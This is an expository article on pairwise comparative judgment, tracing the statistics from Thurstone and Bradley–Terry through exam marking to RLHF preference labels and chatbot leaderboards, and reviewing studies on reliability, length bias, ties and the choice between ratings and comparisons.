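# Reliability and validity of pairwise human judgments of AI output quality

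## How pairwise choices become quality scores

Comparative judgment measures quality by repeatedly asking people which of two pieces of work is better and fitting a scale to their choices. Psychologists worked out the theory in the 1920s. Exam researchers in Britain later used it, first to compare exam standards and then to grade student work. AI developers now rely on people's choices between answers to train language models and to rank finished models on public leaderboards. A judge is anyone who makes one of these choices, and a labeler is a judge of AI output whose choices become data for training or evaluation.

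Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair of AI answers in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. In February 2025, two chatbots received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and centers on the idea that a fish with three seconds of memory finds every lap of the bowl new. There is no answer key, so a labeler picks one. The choice becomes a preference label, which records that this person preferred this response to the other for this prompt.

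Judges can also disagree about a pair of school scripts. The education blogger David Didau had teachers and PhDs in creative writing judge the same writing by Year 5 pupils (aged nine or ten). The two groups mostly agreed, but of two pupils whom both put near the bottom, one did better with the PhDs and the other with the teachers. The script the PhDs favored was hard to read, and Didau thought this might have mattered.

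One choice of this kind tells us very little. The method depends on what happens when there are hundreds of them.

### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that people judge inconsistently. Someone shown the same two handwriting samples on different days will sometimes change their choice. Thurstone proposed that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that people prefer whichever sample looks better at the time. Sample A therefore wins nearly every time if it typically looks far better than sample B, and about half the time if the two are close. This variation allows the share of wins to measure how far apart the samples are in perceived quality. If people always made the same choice, the wins would show only which sample they preferred.

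Under the law, the distance between A and B is the share of comparisons that A wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, multiplied by the spread of the difference between their perceived qualities. That spread depends on how much each sample's perceived quality fluctuates and whether the two fluctuate together. Both may rise when a judge is in a generous mood, or one may fall because the other sample is very good and makes it look worse. Thurstone set out five versions of the law, each with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, all samples fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance is 1.414 times the figure from the normal curve. If A wins 84% of the time, that figure is about 1, so A and B are about 1.4 units apart, where one unit is the spread of a single sample's perceived quality.

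Thurstone built the law for one person who judges the same pairs repeatedly. Real projects use a group in which each person sees a pair once. To apply the law to a group, Thurstone had to assume that perceived quality also follows a normal curve across its members. Thurstone thought this was safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the work. The assumption would fail if, for example, half the labelers loved bulleted lists and half detested them.

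Thurstone also saw that the method does not test whether the judges are right. The companion paper *Three Psychophysical Laws* calls the shares used in the law "merely proportions of similar judgments", because nothing outside the judges' perceptions determines which choice is correct.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most users of comparative judgment now fit a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. It keeps the picture of fluctuating perceptions but assumes a slightly different shape for the fluctuations, which makes the arithmetic easier. Give item A a quality value a, and item B a value b. Then

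P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two values, which is measured in logits. Adding 5 to every value changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts usually set the average or one chosen item to zero.

| Gap between A and B (logits) | Odds that A wins | Share of comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
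| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Running the formula backwards turns choices into values, with the gap between two values equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose essay A beats essay B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats essay C in three out of four. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, or a gap of 1.1 logits. If C is set at 0, then B is at 1.1 and A is at 2.2. The model then predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared them.

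Indirect comparisons like this one make the method practical, since 100 essays form 4,950 possible pairs. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) gives the common rule of thumb, which is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are essays. For 100 essays that means 1,000 comparisons, with each essay appearing in about 20. Software then starts from rough values based on wins and losses and adjusts them repeatedly until the predicted wins match the observed ones as closely as possible. This works only if chains of comparisons link all the essays. It also fails for an essay that wins every comparison, because any finite value would predict at least some losses, so the estimate grows without limit.

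The model assumes that quality runs along a single line. This lets it describe the win rates of all 4,950 pairs with 99 free numbers, although each pair could in principle have its own rate. But judges may tend to prefer A to B for its argument, B to C for its style and C to A for its grammar. No set of values can reproduce such circular preferences, as Fang and colleagues point out for rock–paper–scissors, yet the software will still produce a scale.

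### From exam scripts to AI answers

In *Let's stop marking exams*, Alastair Pollitt (2004), who worked for the Cambridge exam board, proposed replacing marking altogether with paired comparisons. Examiners in England had already used such comparisons for more than ten years, mainly to check whether similar exams were equally demanding. Pollitt argued that marking breaks a performance into many small decisions because these are easy to score consistently, and that question writers then distort their questions to suit. He preferred to ask examiners directly which script is better.

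Pollitt's main technical argument was that a judge's personal standard cancels out. A severe judge might take an amount s off the perceived quality of every script. When that judge compares two scripts of quality a and b, the difference is (a − s) − (b − s), which equals a − b. A lenient judge's standard cancels in the same way. The obstacle was the time required. Pollitt estimated that examiners could make about 10 comparisons per script in the time they spent on marking, while 25 would always be a safe number for building a scale. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) later reported recommendations of 12 to 37 comparisons per item from a review of earlier projects, and argued for 41.

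Scanned scripts and web browsers removed most of the practical difficulty. No More Marking, a British company that runs such assessments, has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017 and assessed over 3 million pieces of writing. It has also offered AI judges since 2025. In a guide for parents, the company recommends a mix of 90% AI and 10% human judgments, and says AI and human judges agree 80–85% of the time, as often as two humans do. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes a trial in which 5,251 pupils from 44 schools wrote about improving the environment, and the AI agreed with 81% of the human decisions.

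AI developers use pairwise choices because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects preference labels, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well on the reward model. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

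The software fits the network using the Bradley–Terry formula. For each labeled pair, it substitutes the two reward scores for a and b and calculates the probability of the labeler's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

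Much of the information in human judgments is lost when they are converted to scores. Some interfaces ask labelers how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. A win also doesn't show that a response is good, since both responses may be wrong and the label records only which was less bad.

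Leaderboards use the same formula for a different purpose. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric. They fit a Bradley–Terry value to each model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still does so, with an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers.

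Arena publishes scores on a scale borrowed from chess ratings rather than in logits. On this scale, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. One logit is therefore about 174 points. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The seven-point lead is 0.04 logits, so setting ties aside, voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Even against the model in fifteenth place, at 1,493, the leader would win only about 55% of the time.

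Arena's votes can also be used to check Pollitt's claim about standards, because "both are bad" is an absolute verdict while a vote for one answer is a relative one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Over the whole period, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters grew harder to please. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

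So the subtraction seems to cancel severity, but not differences in taste. A judge who values rhyme and a judge who values wit may choose different goldfish poems, however strict or lenient each of them is.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a result would repeat with other judges, with other pairs or on another day. Validity is how well the judgments reflect the quality they are meant to measure, such as helpfulness or writing skill. Researchers call this quality the construct.

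In a hypothetical example, 100 labelers each compare two answers to a question about the capital of Australia. A long, confident, well-organized answer names Sydney, and a one-line answer correctly names Canberra. The labelers are in a hurry and don't check, and 95 choose the long answer. A week later, another 100 labelers choose in much the same way. The gap between the two answers' scores is 2.9 logits both times, so the result is very reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of which answer is more helpful. The choices alone don't reveal this problem because they are, in Thurstone's phrase, only similar judgments.

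Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* explains validity to teachers as whether a result justifies the inferences they draw from it. The same votes on goldfish poems could be good evidence of what chatbot users enjoy but poor evidence of poetic skill.

Reliability gets more attention than validity because, according to Pollitt, a formula can estimate it quickly and cheaply, while validity is difficult and expensive to quantify. Pollitt was criticizing marking, but comparative judgment has the same weakness. In a 1993 study that Pollitt describes, judges of spoken English paid attention to only a few features of each performance, and to different features at the top of the scale than at the bottom. A scale can therefore be internally consistent even if it measures different qualities at each end.

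### What receives a score

The formula is the same for essays, training data and leaderboards, but the input data differ, and those differences determine which of the education researchers' methods an AI developer can use.

Each essay is compared with many others by many judges. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* uses data from a Belgian project as a realistic case. In that project, 55 judges made 1,224 comparisons of 135 student texts on the topic of having children, so each text appeared in about 18 comparisons and each judge made about 22.

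A response in a training set is often compared only once, by one labeler, with one other response. Labelers also compare only responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects a poem about goldfish to a piece of tax advice. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which estimates a separate value for each response, would be useless here because every response has either won its only comparison or lost it. Fang and colleagues explain that reward models avoid this problem by learning one function that applies to every text, so the score of a goldfish poem draws on labelers' choices among thousands of other responses with features in common.

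On a leaderboard, each item is a whole model, and pooling votes across prompts links all the models. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 8,000 votes per model. By November 2026, Arena had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, an average of about 43,000 per model.

| | Student essay | Response in a training set | Model on a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score describes | One fixed text | Any text, through a shared function | All the answers a model gives |
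| Comparisons per item | About 18 | Often 1 | About 8,000 |
| Choices per judge | About 22 | Over 1,000 | About 3 |
| Example | Texts on having children | Anthropic's early preference data | Chatbot Arena, January 2024 |

The figure of over 1,000 choices per person comes from a table by Chiang and colleagues, which lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people in the preference data that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Even if two conversations make up one comparison, each person made nearly 1,200 choices on average. Chiang and colleagues collected their own 243,329 votes from 90,051 users.

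Jones and Davies give the standard error of a quality value, the typical size of its estimation error, as 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all of the item's comparisons, where p is the item's predicted chance of winning each one. For evenly matched opponents, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so 18 comparisons give a standard error of 0.47 logits, and 8,000 give 0.02 logits, or about 4 Arena points. These are best cases, because real opponents are rarely so evenly matched and their own quality values are also uncertain. The formula can't be used for a response with only one comparison.

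Leaderboards can therefore use most of the education researchers' statistics, such as standard errors or a check on whether two random halves of the voters produce the same ranking. With thousands of votes per model, those checks are not hard to pass. It is harder to establish what the score describes, because a model writes a new answer to each prompt and the voters pick the prompts, whereas every judge of an essay sees the same text. In January 2024, 77% of the conversations on Arena were in English. More votes of the same kind make the average over those prompts more precise, but no more relevant to a hospital or a law firm. Checks on individual judges work poorly for leaderboards because most voters cast only a few votes, and the Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify voters at all.

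For training data, the situation is almost the reverse. Scale separation reliability, the standard figure in education, requires a value and a standard error for every item, so a developer with one label per pair cannot compute it. To find out whether a label would repeat, the developer has to pay other labelers to judge the same pair. But each labeler may make a thousand or more choices, which is far more evidence about a single judge than any school project collects, provided the developer records who chose what. Tests for the influence of irrelevant features, such as length, also carry over, because they use choices in bulk and do not need a score for each response. These tests matter more here than in schools, because choices on similar pairs can offset one labeler's mistake but not a preference for longer answers that most labelers share, and the reward model learns that preference.

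## Deciding whether to ask for comparisons or ratings

A developer can ask labelers to rate one answer at a time instead of choosing the better of two. The rating may be a single score from 1 to 5, or points for each criterion in a rubric. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both answers are bad, and a rubric also shows where an answer lost points. The usual argument for using comparisons anyway is that people compare better than they rate.

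### Two claims behind the method

In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) identified two main claims that education researchers make in favor of the method. One is that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. The other is that experts' pooled choices are inherently valid because the resulting scale reflects their collective view of quality.

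Advocates of the first claim usually cite Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming, but Kelly and colleagues think neither supports it as much as advocates suggest. Thurstone applied the law to things people can take in almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples and short statements, whereas an essay takes minutes to read. The exam researcher Tom Bramley had already pointed out that judges may have to recall the first script while they read the second. They might then fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to avoid. Laming did write that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal" and spent much of the same book on how human judgment goes wrong. He concludes in the final chapter that when people have no objective basis for a comparison, even slight suggestions from others can sway them. He advised limiting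 exams to questions that markers can score objectively.

Pollitt argued that the method does not need Thurstone's psychological theory because it works even where the theory's assumptions fail. Kelly and colleagues reply that supporters cannot appeal to the theory while dismissing its details.

Pollitt also made the second claim, arguing that there could be no better evidence of validity than many judges agreeing that the same piece is better. The labelers who all preferred the confident answer about Sydney show why agreement is not enough. Kelly and colleagues add that researchers rarely define "expert", and that school pupils judging each other's work sometimes produce much the same scale as experts do. Researchers also sometimes remove judges whose choices do not fit the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that validity comes from the experts' collective view.

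Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, largely agree that nobody should take validity for granted, but reply that they never did and have spent years checking comparative judgment scores against tests, grades and teachers' estimates. There is less agreement on the first claim. Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, cites a 2015 experiment in which secondary pupils assessed each other's work, with an average reliability of −0.02 for absolute judgments and 0.86 for comparisons.

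That result does not settle the question, because a comparative judgment score always combines many choices, and Jones does not say how many ratings the −0.02 is based on. If it describes single raters, the experiment compares the combined judgments of many people with the ratings of individuals. A fair test has to give both methods the same number of judgments.

### Comparing or pooling

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared marking with pairwise judgment using two earlier studies of the same 150 essays. The essays were about 500 words long and came from an English Language exam for 16-year-olds. In one study, 17 examiners each marked all the essays. In the other, 16 other examiners compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons.

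Benton and Gallacher replaced each choice in the real comparisons with one inferred from marks. For example, if the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the first marker's marks for those essays and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark. When the marks were equal, they picked the winner at random. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to these artificial choices. To find out which scores were more informative, they correlated each set with the same pupils' results in other English assessments.

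| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with school-based English Language task | Correlation with English Literature result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
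| Comparisons inferred from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons beat a single mark, but artificial comparisons did about as well, so putting two essays side by side seems to have added nothing. The benefit came from collecting 13 judgments per essay and from a model that removes differences in markers' severity. Adjusting ordinary marks can provide some of the same benefit. When Benton and Gallacher subtracted each marker's average and divided by the spread of that marker's scores, almost half the advantage of comparisons over single marks disappeared. The smaller differences in the table mean little because, with about 125 pupils, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of around 0.06.

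Each comparison took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking an essay took roughly 7 minutes (an estimate based on what markers recalled in a questionnaire). But each essay needed so many comparisons that the whole exercise took about as long as marking every essay three times, and the comparisons predicted other results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones reanalyzed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of modeled scores. The raw scores were less reliable and valid in about a fifth of cases. So modeling sometimes matters, but pooling the choices is often enough.

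Ratings also improve when raters have something concrete to rate against. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, used 183 texts by Belgian primary pupils explaining to an alien what a school is. Two university students rated every text against five sample texts of increasing quality. Two other groups of six students, one trained and one untrained, made about 1,350 comparisons per group. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.91, against 0.82 for the trained group's comparisons and 0.79 for the untrained group's. The ratings correlated at 0.87 and 0.81 with the scores from the two sets of comparisons, so all three groups were probably judging much the same thing. Every student worked for about four hours, so the ratings took a third of the total time that each set of comparisons did.

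There were only two raters, and someone first had to choose and describe the sample texts, which suit only this task. The ratings also bunched together, with half the texts falling between the middle sample text and the next one up, compared with only a third on the trained group's comparison scale. A developer who needs to separate good answers from very good ones might therefore accept the extra work of making comparisons.

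There may be quicker ways to pool ratings. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes a method in which markers choose a broad level for each skill but not an exact mark within it, because deciding on the exact mark is slow and difficult. The time saved could be used to have a second or third person mark each essay.

A leaderboard with thousands of votes per model would benefit from pooling whether it used comparisons or ratings. The quality of a single comparison matters more in a training set with one label per pair, because no second judge checks each label. The reward model does still pool labels across prompts.

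### Thirty legal tasks

The most direct evidence on this comes from lawyers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, took 30 tasks from a collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting counterarguments to a brief. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. This gave the answers an intended order of quality that did not depend on comparisons or ratings.

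The judges were 51 practicing attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, an attorney saw one answer from each level and either scored all three on a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or compared each pair. Attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
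|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Both rows describe the same judgments. In the first row, the rank correlation, comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues pooled all the attorneys' judgments on a task, ranked the three levels, and checked that ranking against the intended one. In the second row, the win rate, comparisons are right two times in three and rubrics are slightly better than chance. The win rate is the share of individual judgments in which an attorney preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it more points, with a tie on the rubric counting as half.

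Pooling judgments increases the advantage of comparisons over rubric scores. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the figure for rubric scores, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because analysts average rubric scores instead of counting them as votes, but it is close to the observed results. Depending on the two levels involved, pooled comparisons ordered them correctly in 83% to 97% of tasks, while pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%.

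The rank correlation then widens the difference further. With only three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighboring levels in the correct order lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Its average is close to 1 for a method that usually gets all three levels in order and close to 0 for one that orders them almost at random.

More attorneys would not necessarily have made the rubric rankings more accurate. Yang and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons approach the intended order as long as individual choices are right more often than wrong and are sufficiently independent. Pooled rubric scores approach whatever order the rubric produces, which may be wrong. These rubrics often failed to separate the answers at all. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on a single criterion across quality levels, the scores were equal about three-quarters of the time. A better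 rubric might have ranked the answers more accurately.

The 67% is therefore a better guide than the 0.908 to how far to trust one preference label. Even the 67% needs a correction, because the better answers were also longer. An attorney who always picked the longer answer would have picked the one from the higher level in 99.3% of the comparisons.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons of these pairs, but they won 43.7% against the longer, rewritten answers.

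Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. In percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few attorneys, and its confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

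Under the model, the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long, not far above the 54% for rubrics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and longer answers may earn more rubric points too. The majority of 17 choices that are each right 57% of the time is right only about 72% of the time, so much of the near-perfect rank correlation probably depends on length as well.

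This doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and be more useful, and rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change more than its length. But their speed suggests they were not reading closely. Half the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, and the longer answer was typically no more than twice the length of the shorter, so many pairs must have totaled at least 1,800 words. At the 300 words a minute that Benton and Gallacher's examiners managed, reading such a pair would take at least six minutes, but the attorneys' median time was under two minutes. Yang and colleagues accept that shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer may explain part of the time saved.

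AI judges need the same caution. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-quality answer in 89% of its comparisons, compared with 67% for the attorneys. This is less impressive than it seems, because choosing by length alone would have given the right answer 99% of the time.

Comparison does not necessarily make judges more sensitive to length. Benton and Gallacher found that essay length was no more closely linked to comparison scores than to the principal examiner's marks, though their judges were experienced markers of that exam.

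### Translations and chatbot answers

Two studies from 2025 changed the format but kept the judges and the material the same. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of the two was better. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

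| Agreement among translators (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation produced hardly more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time. The clearest gain came from showing people both translations while they marked errors. When two systems made the same mistake in Chinese-to-English translation, translators marked it identically in both 27% of the time when they worked on one text at a time and 67.5% of the time when they saw the two side by side. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the one-at-a-time judgments date from 2023 and the rest from 2024. Song and colleagues still see a use for simply choosing the better translation, because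 it ranked the systems in nearly the same order at about two-thirds of the cost.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both formats on 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, the kind of data that developers use in RLHF. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the ratings scored 0.48 and the comparisons, which included how much better the preferred response was, scored 0.43. When Dsouza and Kovatchev counted only which response was better, the ratings scored 0.38 and the comparisons 0.40. They found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous.

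When the same person compared two responses and also rated them, the two verdicts matched only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. A developer who switches formats may therefore get similarly reliable data that favors different responses.

Neither study supports a general rule that people are better at comparing than rating. Comparisons make sense when each judgment has to be quick, when nobody can write a good rubric, or when only the better answer needs to be identified, as in fitting a reward model. Ratings make more sense when someone needs to know why an answer is poor or whether it is good enough to use. For example, a hospital needs to know whether an answer is safe, which it can't learn just from knowing that the answer was better than another.

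### Ties, strength of preference and order

A developer who chooses comparisons must also decide whether to let labelers call a tie. The attorneys in JudgmentBench had to pick a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev allowed "no preference", and people chose it 20% of the time. The translators marked ties in 16% to 19% of their simple choices.

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so the analyst has to decide how to handle them. Suppose 100 labelers compare two answers, and 48 prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 see no difference. Dropping the ties gives A 60% of the wins and a lead of 0.41 logits. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives A 58% and a lead of 0.32 logits. If there is no tie option and the undecided labelers choose at random, A will also get about 58%, with some added noise. But if all 20 pick the longer answer, and that is A, its share rises to 68% and its lead to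 0.75 logits. People with no real preference are probably the easiest to sway with an irrelevant feature, which is a good reason to offer a tie option.

Ties in pairwise comparisons hide small differences between systems. In one comparison of two English-to-German systems, translators called 37% of their simple choices ties. The system that came out slightly ahead in those choices was not the one that led when the translators marked errors, though its lead was small enough to be chance. Detailed error marking separates close systems better, but Song and colleagues warn that some of the differences it finds may be noise from the raters.

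Asking labelers how much better the winner is captures some information that is lost when they only pick a winner. Song and colleagues used a five-point scale on which a translation lost two points for being much worse than its rival and one point for being worse. The drawback is that labelers' personal standards affect the results again. A labeler's severity cancels out when they only pick a winner, but one person's "much better" may be another's "a little better". Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar pattern between language models and people, who agreed moderately on which response was better but poorly on how much better it was.

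Strength ratings are still useful for finding pairs that need another look. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the two labelers were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale for 13% of pairs, so they preferred opposite responses and at least one of them felt strongly. Removing those pairs raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.72. Removing the worst disagreements will always raise agreement somewhat, and the discarded pairs may include real differences in taste as well as mistakes.

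The effect of answer order is easier to deal with. Suppose two models are equally good but labelers favor the first answer by 0.2 logits. If the same model always comes first, it will win 55% of the time and look better than it is. If the software randomizes the order for each comparison, each model gets the advantage about equally often and wins about half the time. Order still affects individual labels, so a developer with one label per pair will have some wrong labels even though the average is fair.

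The software should also record which answer came first, so that the developer can measure the effect of order. A higher win rate for first answers doesn't by itself prove that labelers are biased toward them, because those answers may be better. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labelers preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. When the same people rated the responses one at a time, they gave the top score to 23% of those that had come first and only 16% of those that had come second, so the first responses were probably a little better.

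## Measuring the reliability of a scale built from comparisons

Bradley–Terry software gives every item a quality value, even if the judges were careless. Some of the spread among those values reflects real differences between the items, and the rest is chance, because each item was compared with only a limited number of others. Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates how much of the spread is real.

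### Computing SSR

The software also gives each value a standard error. To compute SSR, an analyst takes the variance of the fitted values and the average of the squared standard errors. This average, called the mean squared error, estimates how much variance chance has added.

SSR = (variance of fitted values − mean squared error) / variance of fitted values

Suppose the fitted values for a set of essays have a variance of 2.0 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Subtracting the error from the variance gives an estimated true variance of 1.5, so SSR is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Many papers write the formula as G² / (1 + G²), where G² is the true variance divided by the mean squared error. Here G² is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, which also gives an SSR of 0.75. Published SSR values are not always safe to reuse. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated SSR for every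 dataset they collected, partly because some earlier researchers may have used a faulty version of the formula.

Researchers have usually treated an SSR of 0.7 as acceptable. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, a scale with that SSR puts about 82% of all pairs of essays in the right order. The figure is 85% at an SSR of 0.8 and 90% at 0.9. Most of the mistakes involve essays of similar quality. In the example above, when two essays have fitted values half a logit apart, their order is right only about two times in three.

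SSR depends on the items as well as the judging. Suppose someone adds a few garbled essays to the set, and the variance rises to 4.0 while the standard errors stay the same. SSR then rises to 0.875, even though the judges are no better at separating the original essays. For the same reason, a developer who compares five versions of one chatbot should expect a lower SSR than one who includes a much weaker model, even if their labelers are equally careful.

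### Comparing two groups of judges

Split-half reliability compares two scales, while SSR uses a single scale and the model's own standard errors. The analyst divides the judges at random into two groups, fits a scale to each group's choices, and correlates the two sets of values. Because the result depends partly on how the judges are divided, the analyst repeats this, typically 100 times, and takes the median. Dividing the essays instead of the judges would not work, because it would remove many of the comparisons that connect the essays on a common scale.

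Jones and Davies prefer split-half reliability because readers can see what it means. They also give an example in which two groups, separate from the start, judged the same 18 test answers and produced scales that correlated at 0.90.

Split-half reliability is normally lower than SSR, even when nothing is wrong, because each scale uses only half the choices. In the example with an SSR of 0.75, halving the data would roughly double the mean squared error, from 0.5 to 1.0. The true variance would still be 1.5, so the fitted values would have a variance of 2.5, and each half would have an SSR of 0.6. The two scales should also correlate at about 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on ordinary tests, corrects for the lost data by converting a split-half correlation r into 2r / (1 + r), which here is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75.

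Neither figure uses the true values, which nobody knows in a real project. In a simulation, researchers can invent true values, generate choices from them, fit a scale to those choices, and compare the scale with the true values. The squared correlation between the true and fitted values is the benchmark reliability, and SSR is an attempt to estimate it from the choices alone.

Researchers in comparative judgment borrowed scale separation reliability (SSR) from the Rasch model, which describes people answering test questions. The mathematics is nearly the same, but comparative judgment pairs two essays instead of a person and a question, and for years nobody checked whether SSR meant the same thing in both settings. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) did so in *Scale Separation Reliability*, using 26 assessments and counting each group of judges separately. The judges included teachers,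 students, professors and recruitment consultants, and the average SSR was 0.80. The researchers split each group of judges in half in every possible way, or in 1,000 ways if there were too many possible splits.

Verhavert and colleagues (2017) found that the scale separation reliability (SSR) from one half of the judges was a fair guide to the correlation between the two halves' scales, with no clear tendency to be too high or too low. But for any single assessment, the two figures could differ by 0.25 to 0.3 in either direction, on the most cautious estimate. The paper classed differences of up to 0.3 as small, which is generous, because a scale with an SSR of 0.8 might then correlate at only 0.5 with the scale from a similar group of judges.

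The halves were also not fully independent, because the software avoided showing the same pair twice. The pairs that one half of the judges saw therefore depended on what the other half had already judged, which may have made the correlations somewhat too high. In five of the assessments, separate groups had judged the same work, which avoids this problem. Even in those, SSR could exceed the real correlation by up to about 0.3.

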